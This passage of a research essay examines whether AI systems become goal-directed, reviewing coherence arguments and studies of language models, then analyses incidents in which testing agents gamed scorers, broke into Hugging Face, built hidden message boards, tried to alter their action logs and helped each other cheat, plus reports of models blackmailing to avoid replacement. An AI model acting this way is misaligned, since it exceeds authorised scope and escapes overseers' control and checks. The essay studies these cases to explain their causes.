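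An experiment could separate a network's goal from its beliefs by putting two objects in view. Suppose a network has learned to steer a mouse to cheese and ignore gems. Experimenters find activity that seems to determine which object the mouse goes for, and edit it to select the gem instead of the cheese. If the mouse then goes for the gem, and probes confirm that the network still represents both objects in their correct places, the edit has changed the network's goal and not its beliefs about where the objects are.

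The test should use new mazes with loops. In some, a dead end would lie in the direction of the gem. In others, the experimenters would block the shortest route after the mouse had set off. A mouse that just steps towards the gem would walk into the dead end, while one that plans would take the long way round and switch to another route when it found the first one blocked. Random edits of the same size would be the control. The team that studied the maze network found that random changes to its activity made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so skilful movement after an edit is not what we would expect from just any change.

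The Sokoban networks would be a good place to start because researchers can already read their plans. Some of their channels represent the positions of targets. An experimenter could remove that signal from a real target, write it onto an empty square, and see whether the network plans a route that brings a box there. Like the maze experiment, this would test only whether editing the network can change the destination, but it would do so in a network that has been shown to plan.

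An edit might work only partly. Redirecting the agent in nine new mazes out of ten would suggest that the network stores a single target, whereas redirecting it only near the places where it used to find its reward would suggest that it relies on habits.

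## Does greater ability make a system more goal-directed?

The maze network seems to combine several competing influences, but a more capable system might not. Competing influences waste effort, since a mouse that wavers between the cheese and the corner takes longer than necessary to reach either. If such waste tends to disappear as systems improve, more capable systems should act more as if they had one consistent ranking of outcomes. Researchers have debated this using mathematical arguments and, more recently, have tried to measure it in language models.

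### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses, and it holds a ring. It pays a trader one cent to swap the ring for a cross, another to swap the cross for a diamond, and a third to swap the diamond for a ring. It now has the ring it started with and three cents less, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this a money pump. The agent could avoid it by ranking the three objects consistently.

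A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends this idea to gambles. It requires four things of an agent's preferences:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences contain no circles.
- If it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

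An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had given each outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*) and always took the gamble with the highest expected utility, Σ *p*(*o*) *U*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the outcome's probability.

The coherence argument is that an agent whose preferences violate the conditions of expected utility theory will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. A capable agent would notice these losses and correct itself, or its developers would correct it. Capable agents should therefore come to act as if they maximised expected utility, and a system that does this competently looks as if it has a goal.

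A forum essay called *there are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem proves even the first part of this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents that meet the four conditions but doesn't show that every other agent loses something. For example, an agent might prefer a clean ring to a scratched one but be unable to compare either ring with a cross. It could end up worse off by swapping the clean ring for the cross and then the cross for the scratched ring. But it can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up, without deciding how rings compare with crosses.

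### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, who later led the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, made a different objection. Even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, he argued, this alone tells us nothing about how they will behave. Take any policy π that always does the same thing after the same history, where a history is a complete record of events so far, and define

*U*(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

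If the utility function *U* can depend on the whole history, we can define it so that a given policy π always scores 1. Every policy therefore perfectly maximises some utility function. This is true of both the window planner and a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. MacDermott and colleagues exclude a system's own actions from their measure for this reason.

Under this construction, the agent that paid three cents to get back its own ring also need not have made a mistake, because it may have wanted exactly that series of trades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a human example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted the trip.

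The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who broadly agrees with Shah, considered the reply that utility should depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. He found that this excludes some reasonable aims. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment wouldn't be enough to tell whether she succeeded.

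It also doesn't make inconsistency observable. After three trades, the agent is slightly older and remembers them, so it is not strictly back in the same state. We ignore such differences because they seem unimportant to us, but nothing in the mathematics determines which differences an agent may care about. An observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs faces the same problem, because strange enough beliefs can justify almost any choice. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor way to predict real behaviour.

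### Pressure without proof

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. In her view, an agent is coherent when its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, not just preferences an observer could invent to fit that behaviour.

She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying the conversation. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple has a reason to settle their conflict, and once they do, they will probably drive off. Similarly, a twitching robot with conflicting urges may have a reason to change even though its twitching maximises some utility function.

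This pressure could lead the agent to reform itself, lead its designers or training to correct it, or cause it to lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace guesses that the result would usually resemble the original agent but with less waste. If an agent is unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. An agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it also achieves less than one that consistently does either, so she expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average.

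She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. In trained systems the pressure is further limited because training can only correct inconsistencies that lower reward. A policy could keep a circular preference among three objects indefinitely if training never offered it trades in which that preference lowered its reward.

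In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Shah agreed that if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, coherence could take it from weakly having goals to strongly having them, though he too was unsure how strong the effect is. He rejected the earlier step from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about outcomes", which he thought depends on how the system is built. Grace granted that the arguments don't obviously apply to something with no preferences.

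Ngo raised a harder objection to resolve, that Grace relies on an agent's real preferences but gives no way to identify them except through behaviour. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which are clearly related to health but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. If he is right, the argument needs a better account of what preferences are inside a network. Until there is one, experimenters can at least specify a set of outcomes in advance and check whether a system chooses consistently among them.

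### Stated preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to get a probability for each preference.

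They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

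The fit improved as models became more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained one. This is a demanding standard, because if each answer independently followed a single ranking with probability *p*, the chance of a circular preference among three outcomes would be *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% for random answers and still 9% when nine answers in ten follow the ranking.

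Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to their expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of an election. In 20 small scenarios, they valued intermediate states roughly in proportion to the good results those states were likely to lead to. When the experimenters replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, this pattern disappeared.

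Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that emerge with scale. Their results show more than Shah's construction would, because the experimenters chose the outcomes in advance and a model could have failed the test. But a system doesn't need much ability to have consistent preferences. A simple score for each object correctly predicted 89.73% of the clear preferences of Brown and Young's small maze agents.

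Consistent answers could also come from the training text. Most writers treat recovery as better than illness and a gift as better than a theft, so a better model of their writing will rank such things more reliably. Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to shared training data. They also report that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this. If that ranking guided everything the model did, it would presumably guide its direct answers too.

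Their most relevant test for goal-directedness used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the ranking didn't predict a large share of the answers. None of these tests required a model to work for an outcome.

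### How much of its ability a model uses

An agent could want a tall tower and still build a short one because it measures badly, or because it doesn't bother to measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

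goal-directedness = (actual return − baseline) / (return at full use of ability − baseline).

The baseline is the average return from choosing actions at random. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow.

In a made-up example, the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random towers average 15.0 cm. One model measures blocks well enough to average 16.5 cm, but it works too fast and averages only 15.9 cm. It gains 0.9 cm over random towers out of a possible 1.5 cm, so it scores 0.6. A second model measures so poorly that the best it could average is 15.8 cm, and it reaches that. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter on average than the first model's.

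The experiments took place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
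- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
- **Combined task:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The experimenters measured each model's abilities separately on smaller jobs, such as estimating one block's height or building a specified arrangement. They then simulated how the model would perform if it fully used those abilities. For the first task, they added the model's recorded measurement errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times.

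The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were tested in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short of full use of their abilities on information gathering and the combined task, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro came next. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores.

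Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Long conversations don't fully explain this, because the Gemini models usually did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

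The models ranked similarly on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, their ranking also roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. The score was not closely related to ability, since the models that did best on the separate jobs weren't generally the ones that used their abilities most fully.

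Eight models are too few to establish how ability and its use are related, and several were already close to perfect on some of the smaller jobs. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's responses. The method assumes that models try hard on the smaller jobs. A model that was careless there too would seem less able than it is, and its score would be too high.

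The score also measures only how well a system pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that stops measuring might be pursuing brevity, if it was trained to keep its answers short. Likewise, the window planner would score badly at reaching a stand that had moved, even though it would score perfectly at reaching the window.

### Systematic and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that greater ability tends to make a system less goal-directed. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argues that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

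His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. These rankings are impressions, and they may partly reflect how many things an entity does. One commenter on the theory agreed that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but pointed out that it is also far more capable.

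A less coherent system therefore does not necessarily have less effect on the world. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On this account, a system that became ten times as capable while its coherent fraction halved would be five times as effective.

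Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory on language models by giving each model the same question at least 30 times. If it keeps making the same mistake, the error is mostly bias. If its answers scatter, the error is mostly variance. They define

error = bias² + variance

and call the share that comes from variance, added up over many questions, "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if none is.

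The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. In all of them, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. Mazeika and colleagues found that models have consistent preferences, which is compatible with this result because a model can be consistent when choosing between two short options and still vary in what it writes freely.

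Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so the length of the reasoning might not be what makes their answers incoherent. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was noticeably more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers the alternative explanation that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The incoherence would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering them.

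The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

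Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a forum user, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measurements don't support this. He points out that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Someone from the paper's team agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

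RobertM's other objection is that a share of error says nothing about its size. The software task makes this easy to calculate. There the error is the squared gap between a model's results and a perfect record, with 1 for each test passed and 0 for each failed. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, then

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)² and variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

For a single test, the share of error that comes from variance is therefore *p*. The table applies this to three imaginary models, each taking ten tests.

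| Model | Expected failures | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes five tests, never passes the other five | 5 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 5 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test nine times in ten | 1 | 0.9 |

The last model is the best of the three, and its errors are the most incoherent. So a rise in error-incoherence could simply mean that a model has stopped failing the same tests every time. The first model might be pursuing a wrong goal, or it might just lack the knowledge to pass five of the tests.

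A wrong goal was also unlikely to appear in these tasks. Hägele and colleagues don't think the training objectives were seriously mistaken for them. Where an objective is mistaken, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink. Averaging the answers from *E* attempts divided the variance by *E* but left the bias unchanged, so averaging would not correct a model that consistently aimed at the wrong thing.

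### A test that combines the measures

These studies measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. Three imaginary models in Blocksworld, all instructed to build tall towers, show how this could happen.

| Behaviour | Are its stated preferences consistent? | Does it use its ability for the assigned goal? | Are its errors systematic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says taller is better, but measures each block once | Yes | Partly | No |
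| Measures carefully, then builds the shortest tower it can | Perhaps | No, it scores below 0 | Yes |
| Follows instructions as well as it can, but states preferences at random | No | Yes | Depends on its abilities |

Only the second model is a clear case of pursuing an unintended goal, and no single one of the three measures would identify it. Its preferences might look ordinary. Its score below 0 shows that it works against the assigned goal, but not what goal it pursues instead. Its consistent errors could also come from a fault, such as reading every height upside down.

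There is fairly good evidence that stated preferences become more consistent as ability grows, but the evidence is mixed for the use of ability and the pattern of errors. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so extending their trends to much stronger systems is risky. Training might also change these trends. One of RobertM's commenters argues that solving new problems through long chains of steps requires coherence, and that developers deliberately train for this.

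A combined test could use a family of models that differ only in size. Suppose that developers trained them to build tall towers in a world where the taller blocks were always red. The test would then include tall blue blocks and short red ones. The experimenters would take three measurements of each model:

- They would ask it to choose between finished towers, fit a ranking to the answers, and check whether this ranking predicted what it built.
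- They would measure its separate abilities and calculate its use of them for two goals, height and redness.
- They would repeat each task many times, sometimes knocking a tower over or removing a block, and record whether its failures still ended in the same kind of tower.

The tasks should be longer for more capable models, so that each model succeeds about half the time. Otherwise, a difference in error-incoherence might only reflect a difference in success rates.

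If ability makes systems more goal-directed, a single ranking should predict more of what the larger models say and build. Their use of ability should approach 1 for either height or redness, and after each disturbance they should find another way to build the same kind of tower. If the hot mess theory is right, the larger models might still give orderly answers to questions, but as models get larger, their use of ability would fall for both goals and their failed towers would have less in common.

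Testing the step that Shah doubts requires a separate comparison. The experimenters could run the same test on models of every size that had learned only to predict text, with no reward for building anything. If the larger ones also worked persistently towards one kind of tower without being told to, ability alone would seem to produce goals. If only the rewarded models did this, the goals would have come from the reward training.

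## Do language-model agents pursue aims beyond their instructions?

The maze mouse and the CoinRun agents never received an instruction, so when they went to the wrong place, experimenters could look for the cause in training. A language-model agent gets its task in words, and the model behind it has learned from a lot of text about how people behave. In a column in Mint, the researcher Rowan Howard-Jones imagines asking an agent to check a bank balance but forgetting to give it the login details, in which case the agent shouldn't hack into the bank.

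An agent that appears to pursue aims beyond its instructions may be doing so for several reasons. If the instructions named an outcome but set no limits, the agent may only have been pursuing that outcome. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks by any route, and the agent may have carried that tendency into a new situation. Or the model may have imitated a character, since its training text contains many clever people who get around obstacles.

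It is hard to tell from the act alone which of these explanations applies. ITWeb reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stress-tested 16 models from various companies. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to achieve their goals or avoid replacement. A model that uses blackmail to achieve an assigned goal could be taking its instructions too far. Blackmail to avoid replacement is harder to trace to an instruction. It could come from a learned aim, or the model could be imitating a character, such as a threatened employee in a thriller.

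An experimenter can make progress by changing the training and keeping the instruction the same, or the other way round.

### New training, same questions

In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues took finished language models and trained them further, or "fine-tuned" them, on very specific tasks such as writing insecure code. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, this sometimes changed the models' behaviour far beyond the task, leading them to give extreme responses, make malicious recommendations and act deceptively. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment".

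A model fine-tuned on code may misbehave without being told to when a user asks about something else. If the original model answers the same question properly, the difference must come from the fine-tuning. So training can change how a model behaves in settings the training didn't include, even when the instruction stays the same.

Misaligned behavior after fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't yet show that the model has acquired an aim. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, based on an analysis of the model's internal structures, in which the fine-tuning degrades the structures that define its alignment. On that account, the model has lost a restraint, and its misaligned tendencies may have been there before the fine-tuning.

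The two accounts predict different behaviour. A model that had lost its restraint should behave much as it did before its safety training, whereas one that had acquired the aim of harming its users should look for another way to harm them when the first is blocked. A single malicious answer is consistent with both accounts, and also with the model having taken on the role of a villain. The case is also a poor example of goal misgeneralisation, because nobody has shown that the model uses its skills to bring about one particular outcome.

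Brown and Young cite this work and a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues as examples of unexpected and often concerning behaviour in advanced models, particularly after further training on new objectives. They point out that such findings show what can go wrong but don't allow anyone to predict how it will. In their own maze experiments, they tried to make such predictions for a much simpler system.

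### What the Hugging Face agents had been asked to do

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI wrote a technical report, and two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote an independent one with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

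The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a secret string, the "flag". The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the specified way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran here with reduced safeguards. Those shares don't show which model was more inclined to join, because they also depend on how many copies of each were running.

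Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI used no such scorer, but the agents spent the following days trying to get a forbidden solution past one.

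### What they appeared to be after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons they gave. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
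| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced them, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

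According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions online, but about 60% were labeled as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Many already believed that their task had no legitimate solution, which makes their interest in the scorer understandable. Whichever they sought, the attack was a means of passing the test.

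In the transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and many acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that outside systems were beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements are hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", though not with its claim that the AI was only completing a task.

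Some of the behaviour was clearly sensitive to results. One agent, which had coordinated much of the work on the message board, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Another agent had set up a trick to run when its solution was scored, but removed it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the trick had a less than 5% chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20% chance of spoiling the submission.

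Other behaviour was less consistent. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. Yet they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with access to the whole transcript could also have read. An agent trying to fool that scorer should have worried about both, though at least one wrote that its thoughts might not be recorded.

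Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents had a wider ambition. Agents tried to get around automated graders and security checks, but they rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and the few examples were weak. Across all the transcripts, the search found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did. The researchers warn that their searches could have missed subtler deception.

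### What training had rewarded

The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on this comes from OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed training runs that had contributed to the internal model and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent got access to the hidden original and copied it, and the training program rewarded the copy.

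In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed its clock, and again earned a reward. Such probing also became more common during training, particularly when the expected tools were missing or broken. OpenAI notes that the line between wanted and unwanted probing is hard to draw, because developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut.

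The message board also had a history in training. During a run in May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it if they found it. Others found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the improvised messages began as a generalisation from that training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant in the training run OpenAI examined, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

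On 6 July, OpenAI erased the messages by moving to a fresh copy of the system that held them. Two days later, the agents had built a new message board. The agent that started it didn't know about another board that had appeared a few hours earlier, so it wasn't copying other agents. It may have been repeating behaviour that training had strengthened, or it may have worked out the idea afresh, since it had an impossible task and had noticed others using the same system. Testing a model without that training history in the same position would show how much the history mattered.

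Impossible tasks were a strong trigger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

If the agents had a general urge to break into things, they should have done so on solvable tasks as well, so this result counts against that explanation. It doesn't distinguish an agent that is trying to do its assignment from one that has learned to get a passing grade, because neither has a reason to cheat when it can succeed honestly. The result would also fit a habit of looking for another way in whenever the expected one is blocked.

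### Whose ends?

An essay in Social Europe argues that the agents had no goals of their own. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by checking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents did badly by this standard, because they kept working on absurd assignments and broke out of their confinement to serve those assignments better. The essay says real agents would have questioned the tasks or escaped in order to be free.

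The essay is right that nothing in the incident resembles an attempt to gain freedom, but it overstates how faithfully the agents followed their instructions. They were told to use only the specified flaw, and they treated that rule as something to get around. An agent following the instructions literally would have kept to the rule and reported failure. OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents pursued something closer to "get a pass", and they attempted it in a way that the wording of the task had ruled out.

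A defender of the essay could reply that anyone who sets a test implies that the candidate should pass it. The agents would then have had two conflicting instructions, one stated and one implied, and followed the implied one. That wouldn't explain why they chose the implied one. A possible explanation is that, by OpenAI's account, grading during training had repeatedly rewarded a result without checking how the agent got it.

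The hardest behavior to explain by the assigned task is the agents' help for one another. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

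The essay replies that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, that OpenAI had trained them to help each other, and that "sacrifice" is just human vocabulary. The point about vocabulary is fair, since the agents also wrote of "permadeath", a word from video games, and issued each other vetoes and holds like a team of engineers. They may have imitated some of the conduct along with the words. But if training taught the agents to help their peers, they brought that tendency with them, because helping peers wasn't part of ExploitGym's instructions. An agent that found the board may also have treated other agents' messages as instructions, though nobody had given the senders authority to direct it.

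The essay also describes the few agents that objected. One declined to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, on the grounds that this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Since copies of the same model refused in some runs and joined in others, the essay treats the refusals as statistical variation. That may be so, but responses that vary can still follow a pattern. If copies of the model nearly always refused to manipulate a person but rarely refused to cheat a grader, that would be a stable difference in what they were willing to do, though a handful of cases is too few to establish one.

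Much of the dispute is about where an aim must come from to count as a system's own. In the essay's sense, a system does not originate an aim that training instilled, and the essay says that training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination. Both sides can therefore accept that developers are responsible. They still disagree about whether better instructions would have been enough to prevent the attack, which can be tested.

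### Specification gaming, with a possible exception

The attack fits specification gaming better than goal misgeneralisation. In the training cases that OpenAI found, the reward was faulty because it gave credit for copied answers and forced entry. An agent that learned to get results by any available route had learned the behaviour that the reward reinforced. Goal misgeneralisation would also require the agent to behave well in training, but the cheating and the message boards had already appeared there.

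The fit is still imperfect, because the attack on Hugging Face probably earned no reward. The real scorer would have accepted a calculated flag, but the agents believed that it would reject one. They attacked Hugging Face to game the stricter scorer they had imagined, and went much further than they would have needed to with the real one.

Helping peers is the better candidate for goal misgeneralisation. In OpenAI's official collaboration tool, agents that ask for help are normally working on the same job as the agents they ask, so the goals of helping with the assigned job and helping other agents lead to the same behaviour. On the message board, agents with separate tasks asked for help with cheating, and other agents gave it skilfully. This would be a clear case only if training had rewarded nothing but legitimate collaboration, but OpenAI reports that training also reinforced the use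 of improvised channels in rare cases.

### The way into the zoo

In another incident, agents on Tencent's cloud platform were apparently trying to answer a much more ordinary question, "Which entrance to Chengdu Zoo do most people use?" According to Mint, they tried to get around protections against automated visitors on Amap, a Chinese map service, and probed protected systems. Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and said that some agents had "exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior".

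Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that includes Howard-Jones, discovered the activity. The group had already been looking for stray agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how members searched for the odd names and repeated phrases that agents leave behind and traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. That work followed a Reuters report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had traded answers to a timed test on a wiki. Searches like these find agents that overstep, so they can't show how many agents met the same obstacles and stopped.

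In the Tencent case, the group found no evidence that the agents had got into private systems or coordinated in real time. It concluded that agents can depart from their instructions even on harmless tasks, and that other undiscovered groups of agents are probably doing the same. Its members contacted the agents and invited a *New York Times* reporter to question them. The agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible.

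That explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence. A language model can produce a reasonable account of its behaviour whether or not that account describes what caused it. The model was also answering a reporter by then, a different situation from being stuck on a map website. The agents' behaviour would be better evidence. If they tried other map services or looked for visitor statistics, and stopped once they had an answer, that would support the explanation.

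From what is known, the zoo incident fits neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralisation. The agents seem to have pursued the outcome they were asked for, so there is no sign of a different goal. No one has reported how their developers trained them or what the evaluation rewarded. If training had rewarded correct answers however the agents obtained them, this would be specification gaming. If training had always rewarded staying within a website's rules, but had only used sites where those rules never hindered the task, goal misgeneralisation would be the better description.

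The answer also depends on how much one includes in the goal. The agents did try to find the busiest entrance. The person who wrote the question presumably also wanted them to do so without forcing anything, which most people would take for granted, and the agents departed from that. In the Hugging Face case, the written instruction included the limit, so it is easier to say that the agents went against what they had been told.

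### Changing the instruction, changing the training

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level when the same model ran with the system prompt and supporting software of OpenAI's commercial product. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task, encourages the model to stay within bounds.

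The prompt and the software changed together, so either could have caused the drop in cheating. This weakens what looks like strong evidence that the instructions were to blame. Even if the prompt alone caused the drop, training could still be partly responsible. A model may have learned to cheat unless it is told not to, in which case the prompt selects between two learned tendencies.

An experimenter would have to vary both the prompt and the training to separate their effects. Suppose a model oversteps in 200 of 1,000 runs with a plain prompt and in 2 of 1,000 with a protective one. The experimenter then takes an earlier copy of the model and repeats the later training without rewarding any cheating. If the new copy still oversteps in 200 of 1,000 runs with the plain prompt, the rewarded cheating made no difference. If it oversteps in only 20, rewarding cheating accounts for most of the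 overstepping, although a good prompt can hide it.

More specific changes would help identify the aim. The table lists their expected effects on cheating under each explanation, assuming that explanation alone accounts for the behavior.

| Change | Serves the assigned task | Has learned to satisfy a scorer | Imitates a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that a report of "impossible" fully completes the task | Large drop | Large drop only if it expects the report to score well | Small drop |
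| Tell it that nobody will score this run | Little change | Large drop | Little change |
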